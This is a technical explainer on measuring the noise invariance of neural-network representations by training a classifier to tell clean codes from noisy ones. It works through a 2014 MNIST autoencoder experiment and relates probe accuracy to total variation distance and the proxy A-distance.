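# Measuring noise invariance by training a classifier to tell clean from noisy representations

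## What the test measures and how it is run

A neural network turns its input, such as an image or a speech recording, into a vector of numbers and computes its answer from that vector. Noise in the input can change the vector. To find out whether it does so in a recognisable way, researchers train a separate classifier to distinguish the network's vectors for clean inputs from its vectors for noisy ones, then test it on new vectors. If the classifier does little better than guessing, they call the network's representation invariant to the noise. *Learning unbiased features* (Li, Swersky and Zemel, 2014) used this test to compare several small image networks, and *What Actually Makes Correlation-Based SSL Distillation Noise-Robust?* (Ritter-Gutierrez, Chen and Chng, 2026) applied a version of it to speech models.

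The test takes little compute and yields a single percentage, but it directly measures only one of several relevant properties. People use the word "invariant" for at least two different properties of a network, and they often care most about a third, which is that the network still performs its task when its inputs are noisy.

### Encoder, code and noise

MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, stores each digit as a grid of 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, so a network receives an image of a 3 as a list of 784 brightness values. The *encoder* is the part of the network that turns those values into the vector under study, called the *code* (also called the representation, latent code or activations). The encoders of Li and colleagues had one layer of 100 units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the pixels and converts it to a number between 0 and 1, so the code of a 3 is a list of 100 such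 numbers. Their networks were autoencoders, which pair the encoder with a decoder that tries to rebuild the image from the code. A network built to name the digit needs no decoder, and the experimenter picks a layer and treats everything up to it as the encoder. The part that turns the code into the answer is the *task head*.

The noise in this example sets each pixel to 0 independently with some probability p, so at p = 0.2 it overwrites about 157 of the 784 values. Most of an MNIST image is background, which is already 0, so the visible effect is a digit with holes in its strokes. The 100 weighted sums lose whatever the erased ink contributed, which changes the code. Part of this change depends on the image and the draw of the noise, but part is shared across images. A noisy digit has less ink than its clean version, so a unit that roughly tracks the amount of ink will tend to have a lower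 value on noisy images. A classifier can use this shared change to tell noisy codes from clean ones, though not perfectly, because a clean 1 has less ink than many noisy 8s.

### Distributional invariance, pairwise invariance and task robustness

The encoder has *distributional invariance* if the codes of all clean digits, taken together, have the same distribution as the codes of all noisy digits. This means that any region of the 100-dimensional code space holds the same share of the clean codes as of the noisy ones.

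An encoder f has *pairwise invariance* if f(x) = f(x̃), exactly or nearly, for every clean image x and its noisy copy x̃.

*Task robustness* is how little a model's performance on its task falls when someone adds noise. It concerns the model's answers, not its codes. Researchers usually measure it with benchmarks of corrupted inputs. *MNIST-C* (2019) offers 15 corruptions of the MNIST digits, picked from 31 candidates partly because each one lowers the accuracy of various models. *uTHCD-C* (2026) does the same for handwritten Tamil characters, and its results vary widely with the kind of corruption. VGG16-BN, an image classifier, identifies 95.8% of the characters correctly when their strokes are thinner than usual, 66.0% under shot noise (the grain of an image taken in poor light) and 11.1% under impulse noise (stray black and white pixels).

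These are three different properties. Exact pairwise invariance guarantees distributional invariance, because if every image has the same code as its noisy copy, the two sets of codes are identical. It also guarantees that a task head which reads only the code gives the same answer with and without the noise. Matching distributions guarantee neither pairwise invariance nor the same answers. Fawkes and Evans (2023) give a counterexample in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* that also applies here. Suppose the code is a single bit, 0 for half of the clean images and 1 for the other half, and the noise always flips it. The noisy codes are then also half 0s and half 1s, so no classifier can tell clean from noisy better than chance, even though every image has a different code from its noisy copy. If the task head reads 0 as "3" and 1 as "8", and was right about every clean image, it is wrong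 about every noisy one. For a balanced bit like this, the algebra in Fawkes and Evans allows any rate of agreement within pairs, from 0% to 100%, with both distributions unchanged.

Fawkes and Evans were writing about a different problem, that of models whose output should not depend on some irrelevant attribute of the input. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) work on the same problem in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, with examples such as a film review in which one actor's name replaces another's. They define invariance for individual data points and call its distributional signature "necessary but not sufficient". Part of their difficulty is that real reviews do not come in pairs that differ only in the actor. Noise experiments do produce such pairs, because the experimenter makes the noisy copy and can check pairwise invariance by comparing the two codes. The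 classifier test trains on clean and noisy codes with no record of which noisy code came from which clean one, so the failure it can detect is one of distributional invariance.

### The procedure

In the running example the test goes as follows.

1. Freeze the encoder. Its weights stay fixed from here on, so the measurement cannot alter the network.
2. Take images from outside the encoder's training data and make a noisy copy of each.
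3. Run the clean images and the noisy copies through the encoder and keep the codes.
4. Label every code "clean" or "noisy".
5. Train a classifier, the *noise probe*, to predict the label from the code, using one part of the codes.
6. Score it on the rest. The share of these held-out codes that it labels correctly is the *probe accuracy*.
7. Compare the probe accuracy with chance. Researchers read a score close to chance as invariance, and a score well above it as a sign that the noise has left a trace in the code.

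The split between steps 5 and 6 matters because a flexible classifier can memorise its training codes. It may label all of them correctly even when clean and noisy codes have the same distribution, so only its accuracy on new codes shows whether it found a real difference.

Chance accuracy is 50% only if there are as many noisy codes as clean ones. Making one noisy copy of each image ensures this, but unbalanced datasets need correcting. The speech data in *Invariant Representations for Noisy Speech Recognition* (2016) held 4,400 clean utterances and 2,676 noisy ones, so a rule that always answered "clean" would have been right 62% of the time. That project used its clean-or-noisy classifier while training the network, not afterwards, and repeated noisy frames until every batch held equal numbers of clean and noisy frames.

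The result also depends on which layer supplies the code. In *Beyond Transcription*, Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues (2025) trained a separate probe on each encoder layer of Whisper, a widely used speech recogniser, to tell clean recordings from noisy or otherwise difficult ones. A recording yields one vector per short stretch of audio, and they averaged these over time to get a single code. Accuracy rose from 58.4% at layer 0 to 90.0% at layer 27, so the test gives no single answer for the whole encoder. Unlike in step 2, their clean and noisy sets contained different recordings rather than copies of the same ones, so the probe may have picked up other differences between the sets, such as who was speaking.

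A noise probe is one kind of probe, a classifier that predicts some property of the input from a network's codes, such as the sentiment of a sentence or the gender of a speaker. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for studying the internals of networks, takes high probe accuracy to mean that the property is decodable from the code, but adds that this does not show whether the model uses it. Most people who train probes want high accuracy because they are looking for information, but with noise probes they usually want low accuracy. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) points out a limitation of all probes, which is that the researcher has to choose the property beforehand. For example, a noise probe trained on zeroed pixels gives no information about blur.

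### The support vector machine

Many kinds of classifier can serve as the probe. Li and colleagues used a support vector machine, or SVM, which treats each code z as a point and finds a flat boundary (a line in two dimensions, a hyperplane in 100) between the clean codes and the noisy ones. The boundary is the set of points where w·z + b = 0, for a vector of weights w and a number b, and the sign of w·z + b gives the predicted label of a new code. If several boundaries would work, the SVM uses the one with the widest *margin*, an empty strip around the boundary of width 2/‖w‖. Only the points on the edge of the strip or inside it, called support vectors, affect where it lies. Clean and noisy codes normally overlap, so the SVM allows some points inside the strip or on the wrong side, with a penalty that the experimenter sets through a constant, C. A *linear* SVM draws its flat boundary in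 the original space. A *kernel* SVM uses an idea described by Cortes and Vapnik (1995) in *Support-Vector Networks*. It maps the points into a space with many more dimensions and draws the flat boundary there, which allows the boundary to curve in the original space. The computation requires only a similarity score for each pair of codes, called the kernel, and not the mapped points themselves. A common choice is the radial basis function, exp(−γ‖z − z′‖²), which is close to 1 for neighbouring codes and close to 0 for distant ones.

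The result can depend on whether the classifier's boundary is flat or curved. If noise pushes codes outwards in every direction, so that the noisy ones form a shell around the clean ones, a linear SVM will miss most of the difference, but a kernel SVM can find it. Scale also matters. *Support Vector Machines*, the manual page for scikit-learn's popular Python implementation, strongly advises users to scale all the numbers in a vector to a common range first.

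### Clean against noisy, or which noise

The probe comes in two common forms. The one described so far separates clean from noisy codes, and chance is 50%. In the other, every input is noisy, the probe identifies which of k types of noise was used, and chance is 1/k if the types are equally frequent. Ritter-Gutierrez and colleagues used four types (reverberation, Gaussian noise, and recorded sounds from two collections called CHiME-3 and FSD50K), so chance is 25%. They also interpret lower accuracy as more invariance. The probe's accuracy was 96.88% on a small speech model trained only on clean speech and 55.02% on one of the models they trained on noisy speech. That 55% is more than double the chance rate, but a reader used to the clean-against-noisy version could mistake it for near-perfect invariance.

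The two forms can also disagree about the same encoder. If an encoder marks every noisy input in the same way, whatever the noise, its codes carry no information about the noise type. The k-type probe then scores 1/k, while a clean-against-noisy probe can easily separate the two classes. The opposite can happen with a one-bit code. Suppose the bit is 0 for half of the clean images and 1 for the rest, always 0 for images with zeroed pixels, and always 1 for blurred images. An equal mixture of the two kinds of noisy image gives half 0s and half 1s, as the clean images do, so the clean-against-noisy probe scores 50%, but a probe trained to tell zeroed pixels from blur is always right. One remedy is to run the clean-against-noisy probe separately for each type of noise, because if the codes for every type match the clean distribution, they must also match each other.

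### Task accuracy on noisy codes

Another, very similar test also freezes an encoder, adds noise to the inputs and trains a classifier on the codes. But this classifier predicts the answer to the task, here the digit, so a *higher* score is better, not a lower one.

Crescimanna and Graham (2019), in *The Variational InfoMax AutoEncoder*, used the same noise as above to compare their own design with variational autoencoders, whose encoders produce a probability distribution over codes instead of a single code. They trained a classifier to recognise MNIST digits from the codes and ran the same procedure on the codes of corrupted images. For the standard variational autoencoder, accuracy was 80% on clean images and 52% when the noise masked each pixel with probability 0.5. For one version of their own design, the figures were 93% and 87%. A third model also reached 93% on clean images but only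 13% under strong Gaussian noise, hardly better than guessing among ten digits. The 52% was the worst result of the five models on half-masked digits, although it would be close to ideal on a noise probe.

The two tests use different labels, and a code can contain information about both or neither. If an encoder used 99 of its 100 numbers for the shape of the digit and the last one for whether any pixels are missing, a noise probe would be right every time, and the digit classifier could ignore the last number without losing anything. If an encoder gave every image the same code, the noise probe would score exactly 50%, and the digit classifier would score about 10% with or without noise.

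That last encoder loses no accuracy under noise, which is why a figure for task robustness means little without the clean accuracy beside it. Crescimanna and Graham had a mild form of this problem on Omniglot, a dataset of handwritten characters from many alphabets. Their task had five characters, so guessing gives 20%. Every model scored between 16% and 24% on both clean and corrupted images. The small drops are very weak evidence of robustness because the models had almost no accuracy above chance to lose.

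## The 2014 autoencoder experiment

Li and colleagues reported their version of the test in a short workshop paper on "unbiased" features, meaning codes that contain no information about something irrelevant, such as the lighting in a photograph of a face. The noise experiment, the third of four in the paper, compares five autoencoders. Noise was easiest to detect in the codes of the autoencoder trained only to remove noise.

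This was unexpected, given the purpose of that design. Vincent, Larochelle and colleagues (2008), in *Extracting and Composing Robust Features with Denoising Autoencoders*, started from the hypothesis that in a good representation "partially destroyed inputs should yield almost the same representation". As evidence, they used trained encoders as the starting point for deeper networks and measured classification error. Denoising lowered the error from 3.46% to 2.80% on plain digits and from 23.00% to 16.68% on digits with photographic backgrounds. These results show that the codes were useful, but not that damaged and undamaged digits had similar codes. Li and colleagues used their SVM to test for that similarity.

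### The five training objectives

All five networks have an encoder f, which computes the code h = f(x), and a decoder g. They differ only in their training objective. L(x, y) is the reconstruction error, for example the squared difference between images x and y, summed over pixels.

A plain autoencoder minimises L(x, g(f(x))), the error in rebuilding an image from its own code.

A denoising autoencoder minimises L(x, g(f(x̃))). The encoder f receives the noisy copy x̃, but the target is the clean image x, so the network has to reconstruct what the noise removed.

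The contractive autoencoder comes from Rifai, Vincent and colleagues (2011), in *Contractive Auto-Encoders*. It adds a penalty to the plain objective:

L(x, g(f(x))) + λ Σⱼ Σᵢ (∂hⱼ/∂xᵢ)²

Each derivative measures how fast unit j of the code changes as pixel i changes, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty alone would favour a constant code, but a constant code makes reconstruction impossible, so training has to balance the penalty against reconstruction. One limitation is that derivatives describe only infinitesimal changes of the input, as *Representation Learning* (2012) points out, while setting a white pixel to black is a large change.

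The last two networks use the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD), a distance between two sets of samples. Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, developed it to decide whether two samples come from the same distribution. For N clean codes cₙ and M noisy codes dₘ, the formula in Li and colleagues is

MMD = ‖ (1/N) Σₙ φ(cₙ) − (1/M) Σₘ φ(dₘ) ‖²

The function φ turns a code into a list of features. The formula averages the features over each set and takes the squared distance between the two averages. If φ leaves the code as it is, which is the *linear kernel*, the MMD compares only the mean clean code with the mean noisy code. If φ also includes the squares of the 100 numbers, the MMD picks up differences in spread as well. Expanding the square gives a version that needs only the similarity k between pairs of codes, and not the features themselves:

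MMD = mean k(c, c′) + mean k(d, d′) − 2 × mean k(c, d)

Li and colleagues used the Gaussian kernel, k = exp(−‖c − d‖²/σ²), which is the radial basis function again. Gretton and colleagues prove that, with this kernel, the MMD between two distributions is zero only if they are identical. With weaker kernels, the MMD can be zero even when the distributions differ. A polynomial kernel of degree two, for instance, cannot separate distributions that have the same mean and variance but differ in how heavy their tails are.

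A Gaussian MMD of zero is therefore equivalent to distributional invariance. It does not imply pairwise invariance, because the one-bit code that noise always flips also has an MMD of zero. The fourth network adds the MMD between clean and noisy codes to the plain objective, and the fifth adds it to the denoising objective.

### Design and scores

Li and colleagues trained each network on 10,000 MNIST digits. They used the pixel-zeroing noise described earlier, and for the two MMD networks they drew fresh noise at every weight update. They chose the settings, including the zeroing probability p, that gave the lowest denoising error on held-out digits, so they tuned even the plain autoencoder for how well it restored damaged images. They then ran the SVM test on the codes of the test digits.

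| Autoencoder | What training minimises | SVM accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | Error in rebuilding a clean digit | 78.6% |
| Denoising | Error in restoring a clean digit from a noisy one | 82.5% |
| Contractive | Plain error + sensitivity of the code | 77.9% |
| MMD | Plain error + MMD between clean and noisy codes | 61.1% |
| MMD + denoising | Denoising error + the same MMD | 72.9% |

Chance is 50%, so none of the five is invariant, although the MMD autoencoder comes much closer than the rest. The penalty lowered the score by 17.5 points when added to the plain objective and by 9.6 points when added to the denoising objective.

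The contractive network hardly differs from the plain one, probably because its penalty was weak. Tuning led to a weak penalty because stronger ones seemed to make denoising worse. A more contractive network might have scored well below 77.9% and restored digits less well, so this score is poor evidence about contraction in general.

The success of the MMD autoencoder is less surprising than the failure of the denoising one, because its training penalty is close in kind to the test. Gretton and colleagues define the MMD as the largest gap in average value that any function from a certain class can have between the two sets. For a code t, the function that achieves this gap is proportional to

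mean k(c, t) − mean k(d, t)

which is positive where clean codes are denser and negative where noisy ones are. A kernel SVM also labels a code by the sign of a weighted sum of its similarities to known codes. If the SVM had a Gaussian kernel, the penalty had already trained the encoder to defeat almost the same kind of function, much as other researchers train encoders against an actual classifier. The 61.1% shows that the penalty works on new digits. It is weaker evidence that the codes are better in some independent sense. The only other evidence in the paper is visual: when Li and colleagues plotted the weights of each hidden unit as an image, those of the MMD network tended to look cleaner and more localised.

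### Why denoising could score worst

Li and colleagues conclude that denoising does not necessarily produce noise-invariant features, but they do not test why. A likely reason is that the objective, L(x, g(f(x̃))), contains the code of the noisy image but not f(x), the code of the clean one. The decoder must output the clean digit, but the two codes do not have to be similar. For example, if missing ink lowers the values of many units, the decoder can learn to draw darker strokes from those lower values. The reconstruction will then be good even though the missing pixels are easy to detect from the codes.

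Rifai and colleagues had made a similar point three years earlier. They wrote that denoising makes the reconstruction robust, which "may only partially and indirectly encourage robustness of the representation", because the robustness can come from the decoder as well as the encoder. Alain and Bengio (2012) supported this mathematically in *What Regularized Auto-Encoders Learn from the Data Generating Distribution*. They showed that when the noise is small, the denoising objective resembles a contractive one whose penalty applies to the whole mapping from input to reconstruction, not just the encoder.

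This explains why a denoising autoencoder might do no better than a plain one, but not why this one did 3.9 points worse, since the plain objective does nothing to align the two sets of codes either. The difference may lie in the features. Vincent and colleagues found that without noise many hidden units learned nothing recognisable, while denoising produced detectors for strokes and larger shapes. A stroke detector has weights of the same sign all along the stroke, so every erased pixel pushes its value the same way. In a unit with haphazard weights, the losses partly cancel. Noise would therefore have a more consistent effect on a denoising network, which would make it easier to detect. Nobody has tested this on the 2014 networks. Size may also matter, since the best networks of Vincent and colleagues typically had about 2,000 units in the first layer, against 100 here.

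Rifai and colleagues measured the average sensitivity of the code (the square root of the contractive penalty) in MNIST networks with 1,000 hidden units. In units of 10⁻⁴, it was 17.5 for a plain autoencoder, 7.87 for a denoising one trained with zeroed pixels, and 0.73 for a contractive one. Denoising therefore more than halved the sensitivity, whereas the denoising network ranked below the plain one in the SVM test. The two results are compatible because sensitivity covers tiny changes in every direction, while zeroing pixels makes large changes that always remove ink. Sensitivity also depends on scale. Halving every number in a code halves its sensitivity, but a classifier that rescales its inputs can still separate clean from noisy codes exactly as well.

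Modern image generators also rely on networks trained to remove noise. Kadkhodaie, Mallat and Simoncelli (2025), in *Elucidating the representation of images within an unconditional diffusion model denoiser*, studied one such network, trained on photographs with many different levels of Gaussian noise. Their code was the average activity of each channel in the network's middle block, averaged again over many draws of the noise. As the noise increased, the direction of the code stayed fairly stable but its length grew, and as the noise approached zero the code collapsed. A noise probe could presumably predict the noise level from the length alone, although they did not train one. A network trained on many noise levels also benefits from encoding the level, because the amount of noise it must remove varies. A small autoencoder trained at a single value of p would benefit much less.

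### Is the contractive penalty an MMD?

In their appendix Li and colleagues argue that the contractive penalty is itself an MMD with a linear kernel. Let eᵢ be an image that is 1 at pixel i and 0 elsewhere. For a small ε,

hⱼ(x + εeᵢ) − hⱼ(x) ≈ ε ∂hⱼ/∂xᵢ

Squaring this and summing over all units and pixels gives

Σⱼ Σᵢ (hⱼ(x + εeᵢ) − hⱼ(x))² ≈ ε² Σⱼ Σᵢ (∂hⱼ/∂xᵢ)²

The right-hand side is the contractive penalty times ε². The appendix writes the left-hand side as ‖h(x) − h̃(x)‖², where h̃(x) stacks the codes of all the perturbed copies into one vector (78,400 numbers for 784 pixels and 100 units). The appendix calls this an MMD because the expression has the form of the MMD formula with no feature expansion.

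The algebra is right, but the name fits only if each of the two "sets" contains a single vector. The penalty compares every input with its own perturbed copies. An ordinary linear MMD over N images would first average all the clean codes, then average all the perturbed codes, and compare the two averages. With D pixels, and so D copies of each image, that gives

ε² Σⱼ ( (1/ND) Σₙ Σᵢ ∂hⱼ(xₙ)/∂xᵢ )²

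The linear MMD averages the changes before squaring, so positive and negative changes can cancel. Suppose a code has one unit and an image has two pixels. Slightly raising the first pixel in one copy of the image increases the unit by 0.01, and slightly raising the second pixel in another copy decreases it by 0.01. The unit's average over the two copies equals its original value, so the linear MMD is 0, but the sum of the squared changes is 0.0002. A contractive penalty of zero forces the linear MMD to zero, but the reverse does not hold. The contractive penalty measures a local form of pairwise invariance, while the linear MMD measures a weak form of distributional invariance.

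The appendix leaves some doubt about which penalties the networks were trained with. It mentions a "stochastic variant" of the contraction penalty that samples noisy codes, with zeroed pixels as the noise. If the contractive autoencoder used that variant, its penalty covered the same kind of noise as the test. That would undercut the main text, where Li and colleagues attribute the choice of a weak penalty to the difference between infinitesimal noise and zeroed pixels. The appendix also writes the Gaussian kernel only for a clean code and its own noisy copy. If the MMD is applied only to such pairs, it becomes 2 − 2 exp(−‖h(x) − h̃(x)‖²/σ²), a pairwise penalty. The main text describes sampling a *set* of noisy codes at each update, which fits the usual MMD better, but the paper does not specify which form was used.

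Training on pairs has since become one of the two main ways to learn representations without labels; the other is reconstruction. Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) compared the two in *Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction*. DINO and BYOL train an encoder to give similar codes to two altered versions of an image. They withstood severe corruption considerably better than a masked autoencoder, which descends from the denoising design and restores hidden parts of the image. The paper's analysis of linear models favours matching codes when the irrelevant variation in the data is large, and reconstruction when it is small. Van Assel and colleagues measured the quality of the codes for later tasks, so their result does not show whether a noise probe would rank the methods in the same order.

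### What the paper leaves out

Li and colleagues do not name their SVM's kernel, so the 61.1% accuracy could mean either that little difference remained between clean and noisy codes or that a linear boundary failed to detect the difference. They also do not say how they split the codes between training and testing. If they tested the SVM on its training codes, all five accuracies are too high by unknown amounts.

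They give no value for p. They tuned it together with the other settings, so each network may have had its own value, and the paper does not specify whether the SVM test used the same noise for all five. Heavier noise is normally easier to detect, so if p differed between networks, the table would partly compare noise levels instead of encoders.

The table has no error bars, although the paper's results on product reviews do, based on ten random splits of the data. The 17.5-point gap between the plain and MMD autoencoders is probably too large to be chance, but the 0.7-point gap between the plain and contractive autoencoders could easily come from the random starting weights or the random noise.

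The experiment also has no raw-pixel baseline. If an SVM could tell clean from noisy images 99% of the time, even the plain encoder would have removed much of the trace of the noise. If its accuracy were only 75%, the encoder would have made the noise easier for the SVM to detect.

The paper reports neither the accuracy of recognising clean or noisy digits nor the reconstruction errors of the five networks. Its experiment on faces does measure task accuracy, and an MMD penalty against differences in lighting raised the accuracy of identifying people from 72% to about 82%. The digit experiment has no similar figure, so the MMD autoencoder's low score could mean that its codes lost only the trace of the noise, or that they also lost some information about the digit.

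## What the accuracy estimates

A noise probe is a *classifier two-sample test*. A two-sample test judges whether two sets of samples come from the same distribution, and the classifier version does this by training a classifier to separate the two sets and using its held-out accuracy as evidence. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016) studied this version in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* and count it as an advantage that accuracy comes in units people can interpret. For a noise probe, the accuracy gives a lower bound on the total variation distance (TV) between the clean and noisy codes. TV is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event.

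### The best possible accuracy

Suppose half of the codes are clean and half are noisy. Any classifier divides the code space into a region A, where it answers "clean", and the rest, where it answers "noisy". Let P(A) be the share of clean codes that fall in A, and Q(A) the share of noisy codes that do. The classifier is right about the clean codes inside A and the noisy codes outside it, so

accuracy = ½ P(A) + ½ (1 − Q(A)) = ½ + ½ (P(A) − Q(A))

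Only the difference P(A) − Q(A) depends on the classifier. Its largest possible value, over all regions, is the TV, which gives

best accuracy = ½ + ½ TV

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove this for codes in *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation*. Their codes represent traffic situations that self-driving cars encountered in road tests.

The best region contains every code that is more probable among clean inputs than among noisy ones. Suppose a code has a single unit that can be low, medium or high. The unit is low for 20% of clean images, medium for 30% and high for 50%. For noisy images, the percentages are 50%, 30% and 20%. The best classifier labels high codes "clean" and low codes "noisy", and its label for medium codes doesn't affect the accuracy. P(A) − Q(A) is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, so the TV is 0.3 and the best accuracy is 65%. A larger training set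 or a better classifier cannot improve on that, because the remaining errors come from the overlap between the two distributions.

The TV is also the fraction of one distribution that you would have to change to make it identical to the other. *High Probability Lower Bounds for the Total Variation Distance* (Michel and Näf, 2020) explains the TV this way. In the example, changing 30% of the clean codes from high to low would make the two distributions identical.

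### A minimum without a maximum

A trained probe uses one particular region, which may not be the best one. Its accuracy is therefore at most ½ + ½ TV, and rearranging gives

TV ≥ 2 × accuracy − 1

This formula uses the probe's true accuracy, which is the accuracy it would have on an unlimited supply of new codes. Its accuracy on a finite test set is only an estimate of this.

For classes of unequal size, Michel and Näf give a version that uses the accuracy within each class:

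TV ≥ (share of clean codes labelled correctly) + (share of noisy codes labelled correctly) − 1

A rule that labels every code "clean" is right for 100% of the clean codes and 0% of the noisy ones, so the formula gives a minimum of 0, as it should, no matter how unbalanced the data are.

If a probe's accuracy is reliably above 50%, the two distributions differ, however crude the probe. If its accuracy is 50%, the probe detects no difference, but another probe still might, because 50% accuracy gives only the bound TV ≥ 0, which holds for any two distributions.

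Hore and Barber (2026), in *Distribution-free certificate of similarity between distributions with blurred total variation distance*, prove that no amount of data can turn a score near chance into a useful upper limit on the TV between continuous distributions without assumptions about them. Suppose a procedure outputs an upper limit on the TV that is correct at least 95% of the time for every pair of distributions. Given two continuous distributions, even identical ones, it must output 1 at least 95% of the time, which is useless because the TV can never exceed 1.

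A finite sample can never rule out a very fine pattern that separates clean from noisy codes. Suppose the tenth decimal place of one unit were always even for clean inputs and always odd for noisy ones. A rule that checked this digit would always be right, so the total variation distance (TV) would be 1, yet an ordinary SVM would score 50%. Computers store numbers with finite precision, so real codes are not strictly continuous, but they have too many possible values for this to help much. Hore and Barber cite results showing that, for distributions over K possible values, even distinguishing a TV of zero from some fixed positive TV takes on the order of K^(2/3) samples. A code of 100 numbers with 32 bits each has up to 2³²⁰⁰ possible values.

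Hore and Barber get around this problem by adding the same kind of random noise to both sets of codes and constructing valid lower and upper limits on the TV between the blurred versions. Blurring erases differences much finer than the width of the noise, such as the one in the tenth decimal place. The limits can become uninformative when codes have many dimensions and samples are few, though less so if all the codes lie in a common low-dimensional subspace. A researcher can therefore obtain positive evidence that two sets of codes are similar, but only down to a chosen level of detail.

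### H-divergence and the proxy A-distance

The same difficulty arose in *domain adaptation*, where a model trained on one kind of data has to work on another. In *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2006) wanted to take a program trained on financial news to label words as nouns, verbs and so on, and use it on biomedical abstracts. Their theory required a distance between the two kinds of text that they could estimate from samples, so they could not use the total variation distance (TV).

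They solved this by considering only the regions that some limited class of classifiers, H, can mark out. If H is the class of linear classifiers, for instance, every region is one side of a flat boundary. The resulting distance is the *H-divergence*, defined in Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, as

d_H = 2 × the largest value of |P(h = 1) − Q(h = 1)| for any classifier h in H

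Here P(h = 1) is the share of clean codes that h labels 1, and Q(h = 1) is the share of noisy codes that it labels 1. If H contained every possible classifier, d_H would equal 2 TV. For a smaller class, d_H is at most 2 TV and often less.

Limiting the class makes an upper limit possible. For m codes of each kind, the 2009 paper shows that with 95% confidence the true H-divergence exceeds the one in the sample by no more than

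4 √( (d ln 2m + ln 40) / m )

where d is the VC dimension of H, a measure of how flexible the classifiers are. For linear classifiers on 100 numbers it is 101. With 10,000 clean and 10,000 noisy codes the margin comes to 1.27, on a scale that ends at 2, and reducing it to 0.1 would take about 2.5 million codes of each kind. The formula covers the worst case, so the actual error is usually much smaller. Even a tight limit of this kind would cover only the differences that a linear classifier can detect.

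The sample's own H-divergence is also hard to compute, because it requires the best classifier in H. For linear classifiers, even approximating the lowest possible error is an NP-hard problem, meaning that nobody knows an efficient method that works in general. Ben-David and colleagues therefore trained an ordinary linear classifier and used its error instead. This gives the *proxy A-distance*:

proxy A-distance = 2(1 − 2ε)

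where ε is the held-out error. Since ε is 1 − accuracy, the formula equals 4 × accuracy − 2, or exactly twice the minimum for the TV. It is 0 at chance and 2 for a perfect classifier.

*Domain-Adversarial Neural Networks* (Ajakan, Germain and colleagues, 2014) computes the distance with a linear SVM, and *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues, 2015) lists the steps. They match the noise-probe procedure, with "source" and "target" in place of "clean" and "noisy", except for how ε is chosen. The researchers train SVMs with many values of the penalty constant C and use the lowest test error as ε, which makes the distance slightly too large.

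The five scores from the 2014 experiment convert as follows, assuming that they are held-out accuracies.

| Autoencoder | SVM accuracy | Minimum TV | Proxy A-distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 78.6% | 0.57 | 1.14 |
| Denoising | 82.5% | 0.65 | 1.30 |
| Contractive | 77.9% | 0.56 | 1.12 |
| MMD | 61.1% | 0.22 | 0.44 |
| MMD + denoising | 72.9% | 0.46 | 0.92 |

The conversion makes the gaps easier to judge because it measures from chance. An accuracy of 82.5% is about a third higher than 61.1%, but the corresponding distance is almost three times as large. At least 65% of the denoising autoencoder's clean codes would have to change to match its noisy ones, compared with at least 22% for the MMD autoencoder. Both figures are minimums, so the MMD autoencoder could still have the larger TV if its SVM missed more of the difference.

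### Many small shifts add up

If the codes form Gaussian clouds, the best accuracy has a simple formula. Let the clean codes spread around one centre and the noisy codes around another, a distance δ away, with the same standard deviation σ in every direction. The best classifier assigns each code to the nearer centre, so its boundary lies δ/2 from each. It mislabels a clean code only when that code strays more than δ/2 towards the noisy centre, and the same holds in reverse. Therefore

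best accuracy = Φ(δ/2σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below z. Centres that are σ apart allow 69% accuracy, 2σ allows 84%, and 4σ allows 98%. For a separation of 2σ, the TV is 2 × 0.841 − 1 = 0.683, the value that Hore and Barber give for the same pair of distributions.

The formula shows why a probe that reads the whole code can succeed when every single unit looks almost unaffected. Take a code of 768 numbers, a common size in transformer networks, and suppose that noise shifts each number by 0.1σ. Seen alone, one number allows an accuracy of Φ(0.05), or 52%. If the 768 numbers vary independently, the distance between the centres is

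δ = 0.1σ × √768 ≈ 2.77σ

and the best accuracy is Φ(1.39), or 92%. The probe can reach this by adding up all the numbers, each with the sign of its shift. The 768 shifts then sum to 76.8σ, while the random variation, which partly cancels, grows only to 27.7σ. For independent numbers that are not Gaussian, Avital, Kontorovich and colleagues (2026), in *Total Variation Distance between Product Distributions*, give a simple formula for the joint TV that is correct up to constant factors.

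Code length therefore affects the score. The same shift of 0.1σ per number allows only 69% accuracy in a code of 100 numbers. If the 100 units in the 2014 networks were independent and Gaussian, 82.5% accuracy would correspond to a shift of 0.19σ per unit, and 61.1% to a shift of 0.06σ. Units limited to values between 0 and 1 are not Gaussian, and they are unlikely to be independent, so these figures only indicate that shifts too small to notice in any one unit could explain the scores.

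The average shift per number is a poor guide to how detectable the noise is, because correlations between the numbers also matter. Suppose noise shifts all 768 numbers upwards by 0.1σ. The best accuracy is 92% if the numbers are independent, but 56% if each pair has a correlation of just 0.1, because the numbers then tend to rise and fall together from image to image anyway, which hides a shared rise caused by noise. If noise instead raises half of the numbers and lowers the other half, the same correlation slightly helps the probe, and the best accuracy is 93%.

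### Size and frequency of the change

Dividing every code by 1,000 leaves the best accuracy unchanged. In the Gaussian case, both δ and σ become 1,000 times smaller, so δ/2σ stays the same. In general, the best region A shrinks along with the codes and still contains the same codes. Any transformation that can be undone also leaves the best accuracy unchanged, including stretching some units more than others.

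Accuracy therefore doesn't measure how far noise moves the codes in absolute terms. If an encoder's codes have a spread of 0.0001 and noise always shifts them by 0.001 in the same direction, the shift is ten times the spread and a probe can be right almost every time. In another encoder with a spread of 100 and a shift of 10, the best possible accuracy is 52%, even though the shift is 10,000 times larger.

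The MMD with a Gaussian kernel of fixed width depends on scale. As codes shrink, the distances between them become small relative to the kernel's width, and the MMD approaches zero. An autoencoder trained with this penalty can therefore reduce it by making its codes smaller and having the decoder magnify them again, which doesn't change the best possible probe accuracy. But it can change the accuracy of a trained SVM, because SVM training is sensitive to scale. If the SVM was trained on unscaled codes, some of the 2014 MMD autoencoder's advantage could have arisen this way.

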